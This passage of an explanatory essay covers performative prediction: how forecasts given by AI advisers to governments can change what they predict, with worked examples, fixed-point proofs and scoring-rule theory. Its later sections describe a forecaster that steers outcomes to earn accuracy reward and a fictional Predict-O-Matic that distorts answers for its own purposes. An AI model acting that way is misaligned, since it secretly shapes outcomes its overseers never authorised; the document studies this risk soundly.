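# Self-fulfilling forecasts and performative prediction by AI systems that advise governments

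## How a forecast can change what it predicts

A performative prediction is a prediction that influences the thing it predicts. Many forecasts, such as tide tables, have no such influence, but forecasts about human affairs can change the outcome because people hear them and act on them. A warning of a bank run can start one, and a forecast of attack can prompt a first strike. Economists and sociologists have worried about this for a century. The concern takes a new form when a government, a central bank or a military command asks an AI system for a probability, because these institutions have far more power than most people to change what happens next. There is little direct evidence about AI advisers to governments, and most of the argument about them draws on theory, the record of human forecasters and toy experiments.

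The classic example is the bank run that the sociologist Merton (1948) imagined in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. In 1932, the Last National Bank is flourishing, with a good share of its assets in liquid form. One Wednesday its president notices factory workers queueing at the tellers' windows, though their payday is usually Saturday. A false rumour has spread that the bank is insolvent. No bank keeps enough cash on hand to repay everyone at once, so each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors a better reason to withdraw. The queues grow, and the bank becomes insolvent within two days.

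Merton contrasted the bank's collapse with the orbit of Halley's comet, which astronomers' predictions cannot change. He called the aftermath of the collapse a "reign of error", in which whoever spread the rumour can cite the closed bank as proof of having been right from the start. Nothing in the visible course of events contradicts that claim.

### Self-fulfilling, self-defeating and self-consistent forecasts

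A *self-fulfilling* forecast comes true at least partly because someone made it. Merton's definition was narrower and covered only beliefs that start out false. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) points out that this condition is sometimes hard to apply. If police attack an unruly crowd and it fights back, there may be no good answer to whether the crowd was peaceful beforehand. Biggs instead used a counterfactual test of whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. If the crowd would have gone home had the police held off, then the police's expectation of violence helped cause it.

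Biggs added the condition that at least some of the people involved misunderstand the causation and think the belief merely reflected the facts. Depositors in a bank panic, for example, do not see themselves as the cause of the failure. It is better to leave this condition out for AI forecasters, because a capable system might predict the effect of its own forecast quite accurately and publish it anyway.

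A *self-defeating* forecast makes the event it predicts less likely. Merton mentioned this type only in a footnote, as the "suicidal prophecy". Governments often commission forecasts in the hope of this effect. For example, a famine warning has done its job if it brings in enough grain to prevent the famine, even though the prediction then turns out to be wrong. But the same effect makes accurate forecasting harder. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasting is generally impossible because public predictions can negate themselves, as *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) recounts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised Covid-19 example in which infections turn out few if policymakers impose social distancing and many if they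 do not. Suppose they impose it when the forecaster answers "many" but not when the forecaster answers "few". A forecaster limited to those two answers is then wrong either way.

A *self-consistent* forecast is one that is still correct after the people who receive it have had the chance to act on it. The forecast need not cause the outcome it predicts. For example, a forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow is self-consistent but not self-fulfilling, because the sun would have risen anyway.

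A self-consistent forecast can also make the event it predicts much less likely. For example, a border garrison might face an 80% chance of attack if nobody warns it, and each ten points of probability in a warning might make it alert enough to lower that chance by six points. A forecast of 80% would then leave a true chance of 32%, so it would be badly wrong. A forecast of 50% would leave a true chance of exactly 50%. It would be self-consistent because it matches the true chance after the warning, and self-defeating because it lowered that chance by thirty points.

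### Why a powerful reader matters

A forecast has no effect until somebody relies on it. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) makes this the first element of its account and lists reasons why people grant a prediction credibility. Good evidence is the ideal reason, but people also defer to a predictor's reputation, follow others who already rely on the prediction, or use it because no other is available. Sometimes an organisation has designed a procedure that requires a prediction as input, a reason especially relevant to automated advice. Once a ministry builds a forecasting system into its routine, officials may use the forecasts because the routine requires them, regardless of how good they think the forecasts are.

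How much can change then depends on the reader's power. A household that expects a recession can put off buying a car, while a finance ministry can change the budget.

A forecast affects its outcome most directly when the reader's own action can settle that outcome. King and Mertens give the example of predictive policing, in which software forecasts when and where crime will be high. A police department sends extra patrols to the predicted area, it records more crime there than it otherwise would have, and the forecast comes true. This can happen even if the amount of crime stays the same, because people will judge the forecast against the crime that police recorded. The same can happen wherever one institution both acts on a prediction and compiles the statistics that later confirm it, as governments routinely do.

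People who have not read a forecast may also react to what its reader does. Merton described two nations whose representatives believe war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, stockpiles grow on both sides, and the expectation of war helps to bring it about. Each side can react to the other's troop movements without seeing its forecast. Biggs describes a bank run in a similar way. One depositor believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws. A second comes to believe it because the first has withdrawn, a third because the first two have, and so on until the bank fails. Only the first depositor needs to have read a forecast. Keeping a prediction classified therefore gives less protection than it might appear to, because if the government acts on it, others can see and react to what the government does.

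The remaining way a forecast can change what it predicts is by becoming public, whether it is published or leaked. Many people can privately share a fear and do nothing about it, because none of them knows whether the others are worried enough to act. A public number removes that doubt because everyone sees it and knows that the others have seen it, so they can coordinate around it. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) applies this idea to prediction markets, where the price of a bet serves as a public probability. The paper is a single-author preprint from a company's research department. It is cautious about the size of the effect, noting that earlier research found the behavioural effects of public forecasts to be mixed and often overstated. According to the paper, the effect should be strongest when the number is widely legible, credible and persistent, and when its audience is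 trying to coordinate under uncertainty. Bank depositors are a good example of such an audience, because what each should do depends on what the rest will do.

A single forecast can affect the outcome in all of these ways, and the effects may oppose each other. Suppose an AI system privately tells a central bank that a certain lender will probably face a run. The central bank opens an emergency credit line, which lowers the risk. Other banks notice the credit line and stop lending to the lender, which raises the risk. Then a newspaper obtains the memo containing the forecast. Whether the forecast has made the run more or less likely overall is an empirical question, which nobody could answer from the forecast alone.

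### The reaction function and the bank-run example

One function can describe all of these effects. If *p* is the probability that the forecaster announces, the *reaction function* f gives the event's true probability, f(p), after everyone has responded to the forecast. For sunrise, f is flat because the forecast doesn't affect the chance. For the garrison, f slopes downwards, so raising the forecast makes the event less likely. A forecast is self-consistent if f(p) = p, and mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of f.

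Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, illustrate the idea with an AI system at a newspaper that predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers consult the prediction when they decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability of a run, given a published forecast p, is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

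The formula subtracts a correction from the forecast, so the forecast is exactly right when the correction is zero. This happens when any one of the three brackets is zero, which gives three self-consistent forecasts: 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper prints 10%, readers stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it prints 60%, the alarm is just enough to keep the chance at 60%. If it prints 90%, enough readers rush to the bank to make the chance 90%.

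All other forecasts are wrong, and the direction of the error matters. Suppose the newspaper prints 50%. The three brackets are then 0.4, −0.1 and −0.4, their product is 0.016, and one and a half times that is 0.024. Subtracting this from the forecast gives a true chance of 47.6%, a little lower than the forecast. If the newspaper prints 70% instead, the brackets are 0.6, 0.1 and −0.2, and one and a half times their product is −0.018. Subtracting this negative number gives a true chance of 71.8%, a little higher than the forecast.

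If the same situation recurs, the newspaper could print each time the probability that its last forecast produced. After printing 50% and learning that the true probability was 47.6%, it prints 47.6%. The lower figure makes depositors slightly calmer, so it is again too high, and the newspaper lowers it once more. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss this kind of repeated correction as one way a forecaster could arrive at a self-consistent forecast. With the bank-run formula, this correction proceeds as follows.

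| Forecast in the first round | After 1 correction | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.6% | 44.6% | 31.7% | 11.6% | 10% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60%, if nothing disturbs it |
| 70% | 71.8% | 73.8% | 80.3% | 88.0% | 90% |

Two newspapers that start twenty points apart thus end up eighty points apart, though each only corrected its mistakes. The forecasts of 10% and 90% are stable, meaning that corrections to nearby forecasts lead back to them. The 60% forecast is an unstable threshold, because corrections lead down to 10% from just below it and up to 90% from just above it.

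The steepness of f explains the difference. Near 10%, moving the forecast by one point moves the true chance by about 0.4 of a point, so an error shrinks with each round. Near 90%, it moves the true chance by 0.64 of a point, so errors shrink more slowly. Near 60%, it moves the true chance by about 1.2 points. Readers amplify a small change in the forecast there, so the error grows.

### What the example leaves out

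The curve is invented rather than fitted to data on depositors, and it leaves out most of what a government would bring to the situation. The depositors in the example respond to a single number, ignoring the reasoning behind it, the forecaster's record and anything the finance minister says. Their response is also smooth, whereas a real reader may have a trigger, such as a rule that closes a bank once the estimated risk passes some level. The Covid-19 case, with its abrupt switch from one policy to the other, shows how a trigger can make every available forecast wrong.

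Oesterheld and colleagues also assume that the forecaster knows f and, more realistically, that the person asking for the forecast does not. Assuming that the forecaster knows f is optimistic, because learning it from experience would require observing many similar banks under many different forecasts, and the events that matter most to governments, such as wars and financial crises, are rare and unlike one another.

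Policy can also change f. Merton ended his essay by following the bank story through to the introduction of federal deposit insurance in the United States. An average of 2,276 American banks suspended operations each year in the four years around the 1929 crash, compared with 28 a year in the twelve years after the new legislation. Insurance was introduced alongside other banking laws, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect. But depositors who will get their money back even if the bank fails have little reason to care about the forecast, so insurance flattens the curve and leaves a single self-consistent forecast.

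### Three honest answers

These simplifications do not remove the difficulty that the example exposes. Oesterheld and colleagues treat self-consistency as their standard of honesty, which is reasonable because readers can conclude nothing useful from a forecast that may be far from the true probability. By that standard, the newspaper has three honest answers for the same bank. More research into the bank's accounts will not narrow them down, because f already takes the state of the bank into account. Honesty rules out 50% and 70% but gives the newspaper no reason to choose 10% over 90%, even though across a hundred such banks the first would lead to about ten runs and the second to about ninety.

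Checking the forecasts afterwards would not reveal the choice either. A newspaper that always printed 90% would see nine banks in ten suffer a run, and its record would look excellent. King and Mertens's central complaint about self-fulfilling predictions is that, because they turn out true, no error signal prompts people or machines to correct them. Under the bank-run formula, any forecast between 10% and 90% is, once printed, within 5.4 percentage points of the true chance of a run. Almost anything the newspaper prints will therefore look roughly right, and an auditor who saw only forecasts and outcomes would have trouble telling a harmless forecaster from a ruinous one.

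If the bank is sound, the result is surely better when the newspaper prints 10%. But a forecaster that picks 10% because it prefers the calmer outcome is steering, which means choosing a forecast for the outcome it brings about. Few people would object to this in the case of the bank. They might object much more if an AI system advising a government made the same kind of choice about a currency, an election or a mobilisation, where people disagree about which outcome is better and nobody has authorised the system to decide. Yet the forecaster cannot avoid the choice by being truthful, since 10% and 90% would both be true.

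There are five competing views on which forecast an adviser should give when the forecast itself can change the outcome. They differ on whether it is enough for a forecast to remain accurate after it is announced, whether rewards for accuracy help or make the problem worse, whether a predictor should ignore its own influence, whether it should instead describe what would follow from each action the reader could take, and whether a public rule should determine the forecast.

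## The view that a forecast is sound if it still holds once announced

One answer to the adviser's problem is to give a self-consistent forecast. On this view, a 40% forecast of recession is sound if the chance is 40% after ministers, firms and households have read it and changed their plans. A government can rely on such a forecast when it decides what to do, and an auditor can check many such forecasts against what happened. The adviser also doesn't need an opinion about which outcome would be better.

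This advice is useful only if self-consistent forecasts exist and a forecaster can find them. Morgenstern thought in 1928 that economics had none.

### Morgenstern's challenge

Many of Morgenstern's contemporaries hoped that the new statistical methods of the 1920s would let them predict the course of the economy. He thought the attempt hopeless because a forecast with enough authority and reach would disturb the economy it described, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the machine-learning theory of such forecasts. Better data would not help, because the disturbance begins only when the forecast is published. Morgenstern believed that predictions about society in general, unlike predictions about nature, faced the same difficulty.

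One of his examples was a chase between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. If Holmes plans to take the train to Dover, Moriarty will try to catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an intermediate station. But Moriarty can work this out and go to the intermediate station, in which case Holmes should travel to Dover after all. The reasoning never ends, because whatever Moriarty concludes gives Holmes a reason to do the opposite.

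Karl Popper called a prediction's influence on the event it predicts the "Oedipus effect", after the legend in which Oedipus fulfils a prophecy by trying to escape it. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he imagined a forecast that share prices would rise for three days and then fall. If traders believed it, they would sell on the third day, so prices would fall a day early and the forecast would be wrong. The example shows that this particular forecast would fail, but it leaves open whether the forecaster could have allowed for the early selling and published a different forecast that came true.

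### Why a self-consistent forecast exists

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions, which the forecaster keeps secret, from public ones, which can change events, and asked when a public prediction of market prices could still come true. In the same year, Herbert Simon asked the same question about elections, where a published poll may draw voters to the side that is ahead (a bandwagon effect) or behind (an underdog effect). All three concluded that a correct public prediction exists as long as the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast produces only a small change in the outcome.

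For a single probability, the proof requires only school mathematics. Let f be a continuous reaction function that takes the forecast p to the resulting true chance f(p), both of which lie between 0 and 1.

1. Let g(p) = f(p) − p. This is the gap between the true chance and the forecast, and it is zero exactly when the forecast is self-consistent.
2. If the forecast is 0, the gap is g(0) = f(0), which cannot be negative because no probability is below 0.
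3. If the forecast is 1, the gap is g(1) = f(1) − 1, which cannot be positive because no probability is above 1.
4. Since f has no jumps, g has none either. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere in between.
5. At that point f(p) = p.

Simon's argument can also be drawn. In a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, the diagonal marks the points where the two are equal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil or leaving the square must touch the diagonal.

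The proof holds even if the people who respond are irrational or badly informed. It also covers the self-defeating forecasts that worried Morgenstern. If f is continuous and raising the forecast always lowers the true chance, f slopes downwards and crosses the upward-sloping diagonal exactly once, so only one forecast still holds once announced.

Governments usually want more than one number. A finance ministry might ask for the probabilities of recession, stagnation and growth, which must add up to one. Every such forecast corresponds to a point in a triangle, and the reaction function maps each point to a point in the same triangle. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem covers this case. It applies to any region of finite-dimensional space that is closed (it includes its edges), bounded and convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). Every continuous function from such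 a region into itself maps at least one point to itself. A self-consistent forecast therefore exists for any finite number of outcomes if the reaction function is continuous, though the theorem gives no method for finding one and no limit on how many there are.

It is less clear whether this reassurance extends to a whole economy. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modeled many markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data.

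### When readers react abruptly

The proof fails if f jumps, as it does in the chase to Dover. Suppose a newspaper announces the probability p that Holmes will go to Dover. Moriarty goes to whichever station the forecast favours, and Holmes, who reads the same newspaper, goes to the other. Holmes is then certain to go to Dover if p is below 50%, and certain not to otherwise. A forecast of 49% is 51 points too low, and one of 50% is 50 points too high. The gap goes from positive to negative without passing through zero, and no forecast comes closer than 50 points to the truth.

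*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which founded the machine-learning theory, uses the same reaction function to show that some restriction on readers' responses is necessary. A forecaster who keeps correcting the last error would alternate forever between announcing 100% and 0%.

Institutions often react in this way because they act when a forecast crosses a threshold. School counsellors in the United States, for example, often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed level. Suppose a ministry released emergency grain only when the forecast chance of famine reached 50%. If the grain always prevented famine, and famine always followed without it, no forecast would hold once announced, as in the chase to Dover.

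Defenders of self-consistency can reply that a forecaster rarely knows a reader's threshold exactly. Suppose the forecaster thinks the ministry's trigger is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40% and 60%. The chance of famine then falls in a straight line from 100% after a forecast of 40% to 0% after a forecast of 60%, and a forecast of 50% is self-consistent. But this is odd advice, because the 50% reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about what the ministry will do and gives the ministry no information about the harvest. And if the trigger is written into law, the forecaster knows it, and again no forecast is self-consistent.

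Simon's proof also drew the objection that quantities such as votes come in whole numbers, so they cannot vary continuously. This is a much smaller problem, because if the result always stays within one vote of a continuous curve, the forecast at which that curve crosses the diagonal is wrong by at most one vote.

### A recession forecast that corrects itself

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the hard part of social prediction is making a correct private prediction, and that publishing it adds little difficulty. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that forecasters can calculate the correct public forecast only if they know the whole reaction function, including how much people will believe them, so the forecast may exist without anyone being able to identify it.

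Forecasters faced this problem just before the Great Depression. The Harvard Economic Service published monthly reports on the economy, and in the summer of 1929 its statistical assistant noticed that the charts pointed to a sharp downturn. Professor W. L. Crum saw no cause for one in current business conditions. He also feared that the service was so influential that a pessimistic forecast could itself do harm. *Forecasting the Depression* retells the story, which Crum told to the economist James Tobin and other students. Crum could guess the direction of the effect, but he had no way to calculate its size.

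Suppose the effect of a published recession forecast is

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p.

The chance of recession is 20% if the forecast is 0%, and it rises five points for each ten points added to the forecast because firms postpone investment. A forecast of p therefore leads to a recession chance of f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. This equals p only at 40%, so 40% is the only self-consistent forecast.

A forecaster who doesn't know this formula can still reach the answer by repeated correction, as in the newspaper example. A forecast of 20% produces a true chance of 30%, forecasting 30% produces 35%, and forecasting 35% produces 37.5%. The distance from 40% halves each time, so the forecasts approach 40%.

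This partly answers Palacio-Vera. If people gave the forecast only half as much weight, the reaction function would be 0.2 + 0.25p and the self-consistent forecast would be about 27%. A forecaster working from theory would need to know which formula applied, but one that learns from outcomes would reach the right number either way. However, the method requires readers' trust to stay the same while the forecaster learns, and several wrong forecasts in a row might reduce that trust and so change f.

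### The general framework

Perdomo and colleagues extended this reasoning to predictive models that make many forecasts at once. In their example, a bank uses a model to predict which loan applicants will default. The bank charges higher interest to applicants the model rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default. The table lists the terms of their framework and what each means in the recession example.

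| Symbol | Meaning | In the recession example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The parameters: the numbers that determine how a model turns information into forecasts | The single forecast p |
| z | One case, made up of the facts known beforehand and the outcome | 1 for a recession, 0 for none |
| D(θ) | The distribution map: the probabilities of different cases once model θ is in use | Recession has probability 0.2 + 0.5p |
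| ℓ(z; θ) | The loss: the penalty for model θ's error on case z | (z − p)² |
| PR(θ) | The performative risk: the average loss of model θ on cases drawn from D(θ) | 0.2 + 0.1p |

A model θ is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower average loss on the cases that using θ produces. In symbols, θ is stable if θ′ = θ minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ′) when z is drawn from D(θ). A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the cases that its own use produces, so each rival θ′ is evaluated on cases drawn from D(θ′).

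In the recession example, the best forecast when the chance of recession is fixed at 40% is 40%, so the stable forecast is also the self-consistent one. The two can differ if a model is too simple. Suppose a model must give the same number to two countries, whose chances of recession are 10% and 50% whatever it announces. Its stable forecast is 30%, which is the best single number but wrong for both countries. A stable model therefore meets the standard of self-consistency only if it is flexible enough to tell such cases apart.

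The optimal forecast is a different matter. With squared error, a forecast of p earns an expected loss of

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.2 + 0.1p.

The stable forecast of 40% has a loss of 0.24. A forecast of 0% has the lowest loss, 0.20, even though the true chance of recession would then be 20%. It scores better because it makes a recession less likely, and unlikely events are easier to predict.

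Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a gain like this into learning, which means fitting the world as it is, and steering, which here means moving the world towards a state that is easier to predict. Suppose the forecaster switches from 40% to 0%. If the chance of recession stayed at 40%, the loss would rise from 0.24 to 0.40 because the forecast would be less accurate. But the switch also cuts the chance of recession to 20%, which brings the loss down to 0.20. The loss therefore rises by 0.16 through worse accuracy and falls by 0.20 through steering.

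The optimal forecast can exaggerate as well as understate. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast, and their formulas also fit two groups of people. Suppose an event would have a 70% chance in one group and a 30% chance in the other if the forecaster announced 50% for everyone. Suppose also that for every ten points a forecast moves away from 50%, the true chance moves two points in the same direction. The stable forecasts are 75% and 25%, and both are exactly right. The optimal forecasts are about 83% and 17%, but the true chances after those forecasts would be about 77% and 23%.

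These examples are the best argument for judging an adviser by stability. A minister who asks for the chance of recession wants an accurate number, and 0% would be off by twenty points. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards reporting true beliefs when the report cannot affect the outcome. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* shows that when the report can affect the outcome, such rules may reward a forecast that does not hold once announced.

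Stability is also easier to verify than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), points out that checking stability requires only the data that the model's own use produced. An auditor can train a new model on those data and see whether it does better. To certify that a model is optimal, the auditor would also have to know what would have happened under every other possible forecast.

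### When correction leads to a stable forecast

Engineers routinely retrain a model when its data change. Each new model then learns from the world that its predecessor helped to create. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process reaches a stable model if people do not respond too strongly to the forecasts. Their condition is

ε < γ/β.

The *sensitivity* ε measures how strongly the world responds to a change in the model. If the model's parameters move by some distance, the distribution of cases moves by at most ε times that distance. Perdomo and colleagues measure the distribution's movement by the "earth mover's distance", which treats each probability distribution as a pile of earth and measures how much earth must be carried, and how far, to reshape one pile into the other. For a yes-or-no event, this is the difference between the event's two probabilities, so ε is 0.5 in the recession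 example.

The other two quantities describe the loss, which can be pictured as a bowl whose lowest point is the best model. The number γ is the bowl's minimum curvature, so a high γ means a well-defined bottom. The number β limits how quickly the bowl's slope can change when the data or the parameters change.

The proof compares two models before and after one round of retraining. If the models start a distance d apart, the worlds they produce differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its minimum moves by at most βεd/γ. The retrained models are therefore at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the original two. If this factor is below one, repeated retraining converges to the same stable point from any starting model. After k rounds, the distance from that point is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the initial distance.

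For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that ε is below 1. This means a one-point change in the forecast must always change the true chance by less than one point. In the recession example ε is 0.5, which is why the error halved each time.

This condition doesn't depend on the direction of the response. Suppose the government answers recession forecasts with tax cuts, so that f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. The stable forecast is again 40%, but each correction now overshoots it, so the forecasts alternate above and below 40%. If the government responds twice as strongly, with f(p) = 1 − p, the stable forecast is 50% and retraining never reaches it.

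| Reaction function | First forecast | After 1 correction | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.5p | 20% | 30% | 35% | 37.5% | 38.75% | Approaches 40% |
| 0.6 − 0.5p | 20% | 50% | 35% | 42.5% | 38.75% | Approaches 40% |
| 1 − p | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% | Alternates for ever |

The tax-cut case also gives the forecaster less to gain from misreporting. Expected loss is lowest at a forecast of 42.5%, but it is only slightly lower there than at the honest 40%, about 0.239 instead of 0.24. A slight exaggeration makes the government act a little more vigorously, which makes a recession less likely, so the forecast overstates the chance of one.

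The famine trigger that lay somewhere between 40% and 60% is a harder case. A forecast of 50% is self-consistent there, but near that value each extra percentage point in the forecast cuts the true chance by five percentage points. If the forecaster starts at 45%, retraining moves its forecast to 75%, then 0%, then 100%, after which it alternates between 0% and 100%. A forecaster that learns only by retraining will therefore miss the self-consistent forecast unless it happens to start there.

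Perdomo and colleagues also showed that the stable and optimal models are close together if the response is weak enough. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss can change as the outcome changes. In the recession example, L is 1, so the limit is fifty percentage points. The actual distance between the honest forecast and the best-scoring one is forty points, which would matter a great deal to a finance ministry.

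The data requirements are a more serious obstacle for government use. Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee for learning from a finite number of cases requires exponentially more cases as the number of variables describing each case grows. A bank can observe thousands of borrowers after each change to its model, but governments see far too few recessions or wars to do the same. The framework also assumes that the same model would produce the same response each time. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that where the distribution map is known well enough to simulate, the forecaster can make up for the shortage of data by retraining repeatedly inside the simulation. However, nobody knows how to build a trustworthy simulation of wars or currency crises.

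### Calibrated forecasts under any reaction

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo returned to Morgenstern's question and found that readers need not respond continuously, provided that the forecaster may randomise. He required *calibration*, which means that when the forecast is 30%, the event happens about 30% of the time. He also required the forecasts to pass every test in a collection chosen in advance. Each test is a function c(x, p) of the known facts x and the forecast p, and the forecasts pass if the average of c(x, p)(y − p), where y is the outcome, is close to zero. For example, a test might check that the forecasts are right on average for small banks.

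One procedure that achieves this keeps a running total of its past errors, giving more weight to those from cases and forecasts similar to the current ones. It then chooses the next forecast so that the weighted errors cancel. If no forecast does this, it announces 0% or 100%, whichever keeps the total from growing. This keeps errors from building up in one direction, even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. After n rounds, the final predictor picks one of the n forecasting rules at random for each request. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as in ordinary prediction, where forecasts don't affect outcomes.

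A simple case shows why randomisation helps. Suppose the true chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is right. But a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50% and a tiny fraction more will be too low half the time and too high the other half. The errors cancel, so a test that treats almost identical forecasts almost identically cannot detect them.

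Perdomo uses the same case as a warning. The forecasts are calibrated, but because they are always close to 50%, they don't distinguish the times the event happens from the times it doesn't. Their expected squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in that setting. If the forecaster had announced 0%, the true chance would have been 1% and the expected squared error only 0.01. He concludes that a good predictor must steer outcomes, and that the traditional standard of matching them is inadequate.

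Supporters of self-consistency need not accept that conclusion. It follows if the purpose of forecasting is to minimise prediction error, but governments have other purposes. Announcing 0% might be the right way to prevent a famine and the wrong way to handle an election, though it scores equally well in both cases.

The warning is harder to dismiss when the reader has a trigger, like the ministry that releases grain at a forecast of exactly 50%. A forecaster can satisfy Perdomo's requirement there by tossing a coin to choose between 50% and a number just below it. In half the cases the ministry sends grain and there is no famine, and in the other half it does nothing and there is one. The forecasts are right on average, but who gets food depends on a coin toss, and an official who separated the two nearly identical forecasts would find that both were wrong every time. Calibration over many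 cases is a weaker property than the one this view started with, that the particular number given to the minister should be true.

### When several forecasts pass the test

The main objection to self-consistency is that it may not pick out a single forecast. The newspaper, for example, had three honest answers. This problem cannot arise under the condition for successful retraining, which is that a change in the forecast always changes the true chance by less. If two different forecasts were both self-consistent, moving from one to the other would change the true chance by exactly as much as the forecast. Defenders can therefore say that the objection applies only where readers amplify a forecast, as depositors do near the 60% threshold. The recession example has one honest answer, and so does every case where a continuous response works against the forecast.

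Palacio-Vera's model helps identify which situations these are. He divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing a route to avoid traffic are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If a group has enough hermits, it settles at one stable outcome, and a forecaster who can make a correct private prediction can also make a correct public one without knowing how many people will believe it. If almost everyone is a tracker, expectations drive the outcome, and whether a public forecast comes true depends mainly on its credibility. This is a problem for the view, because bank runs and other panics involve trackers and are among the events that governments most want to forecast.

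A second reply is that the forecaster is not to blame for having several honest answers, because the situation creates them. If depositors will make either belief come true, there is no single correct probability for the newspaper to discover. This is a fair defence against a charge of dishonesty, but it does not help a forecaster who has to print something, unless the forecaster reports all three numbers instead of one.

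Defenders can also try to limit the forecaster's discretion through the way it is trained. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, describes a training method that steers a model towards self-consistent forecasts. Training normally adjusts a model in whatever direction reduces its loss. A stop-gradient blocks part of that calculation, so training doesn't reward the model for making the outcome easier to predict. In the recession example, ordinary training on the full loss of 0.2 + 0.1p would push the forecast down to 0%. With the stop-gradient, training treats the current chance of recession as fixed and moves the forecast towards it, stopping only at 40%.

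In the bank-run example, however, the same method would still settle at 10% or 90%, depending on which side of 60% training began, so the forecast would influence the outcome even if the forecaster had no incentive to steer it. A rule could fix the starting point, for instance at the forecaster's estimate of the chance of a run if it published nothing. That would at least prevent the forecaster from choosing the result it preferred. But estimates of 59% and 61% would then lead to forecasts of 10% and 90%, even though no forecaster could measure so small a difference.

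Even a unique self-consistent forecast can be undesirable. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives the example of a hospital model that predicts death. If the predicted risk is high, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. The review distinguishes an "appraisal" view, which treats the influence of predictions as potentially beneficial, from a "mitigation" view, in which forecasters should model people's responses and correct for them. Self-consistency fits the mitigation view. A self-consistent forecast is still accurate after doctors act on it, but they cannot tell from the forecast that it is accurate only because they acted.

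## The view that a forecaster rewarded for accuracy will choose among futures

In the bank-run example, a forecaster that only corrects its errors ends up at 10% or 90% depending on where it started. Some AI-safety researchers worry about a forecaster that has a reason to prefer one of the two. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy can increase its reward by predicting the world better or by giving forecasts that make the world easier to predict. A government that asked its adviser only for accuracy would therefore have given it a reason to prefer some outcomes over others, probably without realising it.

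### The perverse donor and the Predict-O-Matic

Stuart Armstrong, who studies "oracle" AI systems that only answer questions, uses the example of a perverse donor to illustrate the problem. The donor is willing to give a charity up to £2 million and has already written a cheque for £1 million. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the amount, then writes a new cheque for a pound less than the prediction, stopping at zero. The only accurate prediction is therefore £0, and the charity gets nothing. If the donor adds a pound instead, the only accurate prediction is the full £2 million.

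The size of the original cheque makes no difference. Armstrong concludes that a self-confirming prediction can be arbitrarily bad, because it need not resemble what would have happened without a prediction. He concedes that real donors rarely behave this way, and that when predictions do change the outcome of real events, that outcome was usually uncertain anyway.

He expects larger effects when a prediction prompts its reader to try something new. In his example, a company that earns $100,000 a year asks an AI system to predict next year's profit. If the answer is zero, the owner assumes that disaster is coming and closes the company, so the profit is zero. If the answer is $10 million, the owner concludes that only the company's riskiest project could earn that much and cancels everything else to fund it, and the project succeeds.

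In Abram Demski's short story about a forecasting machine called the Predict-O-Matic, people trade and vote on the machine's answers, so the answers shape events. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* quotes the story's main passages. One suggests that Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever could come about without politics or spite, because it is "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". In another, part of the machine has begun to think strategically. It distorts some answers for its own purposes, and training preserves that part because it is useful enough to make up for the lost accuracy.

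The claim that a reward for accuracy favours predictable outcomes is mathematical and largely correct, though the story is fiction and so is not evidence about real systems.

### How scoring rules reward honesty

A *scoring rule* gives a forecast points based on the outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q. The rule is *proper* if announcing q maximizes the forecaster's expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other announcement has a lower expected score. Both definitions assume that the announcement does not change q.

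Two strictly proper rules are in common use:

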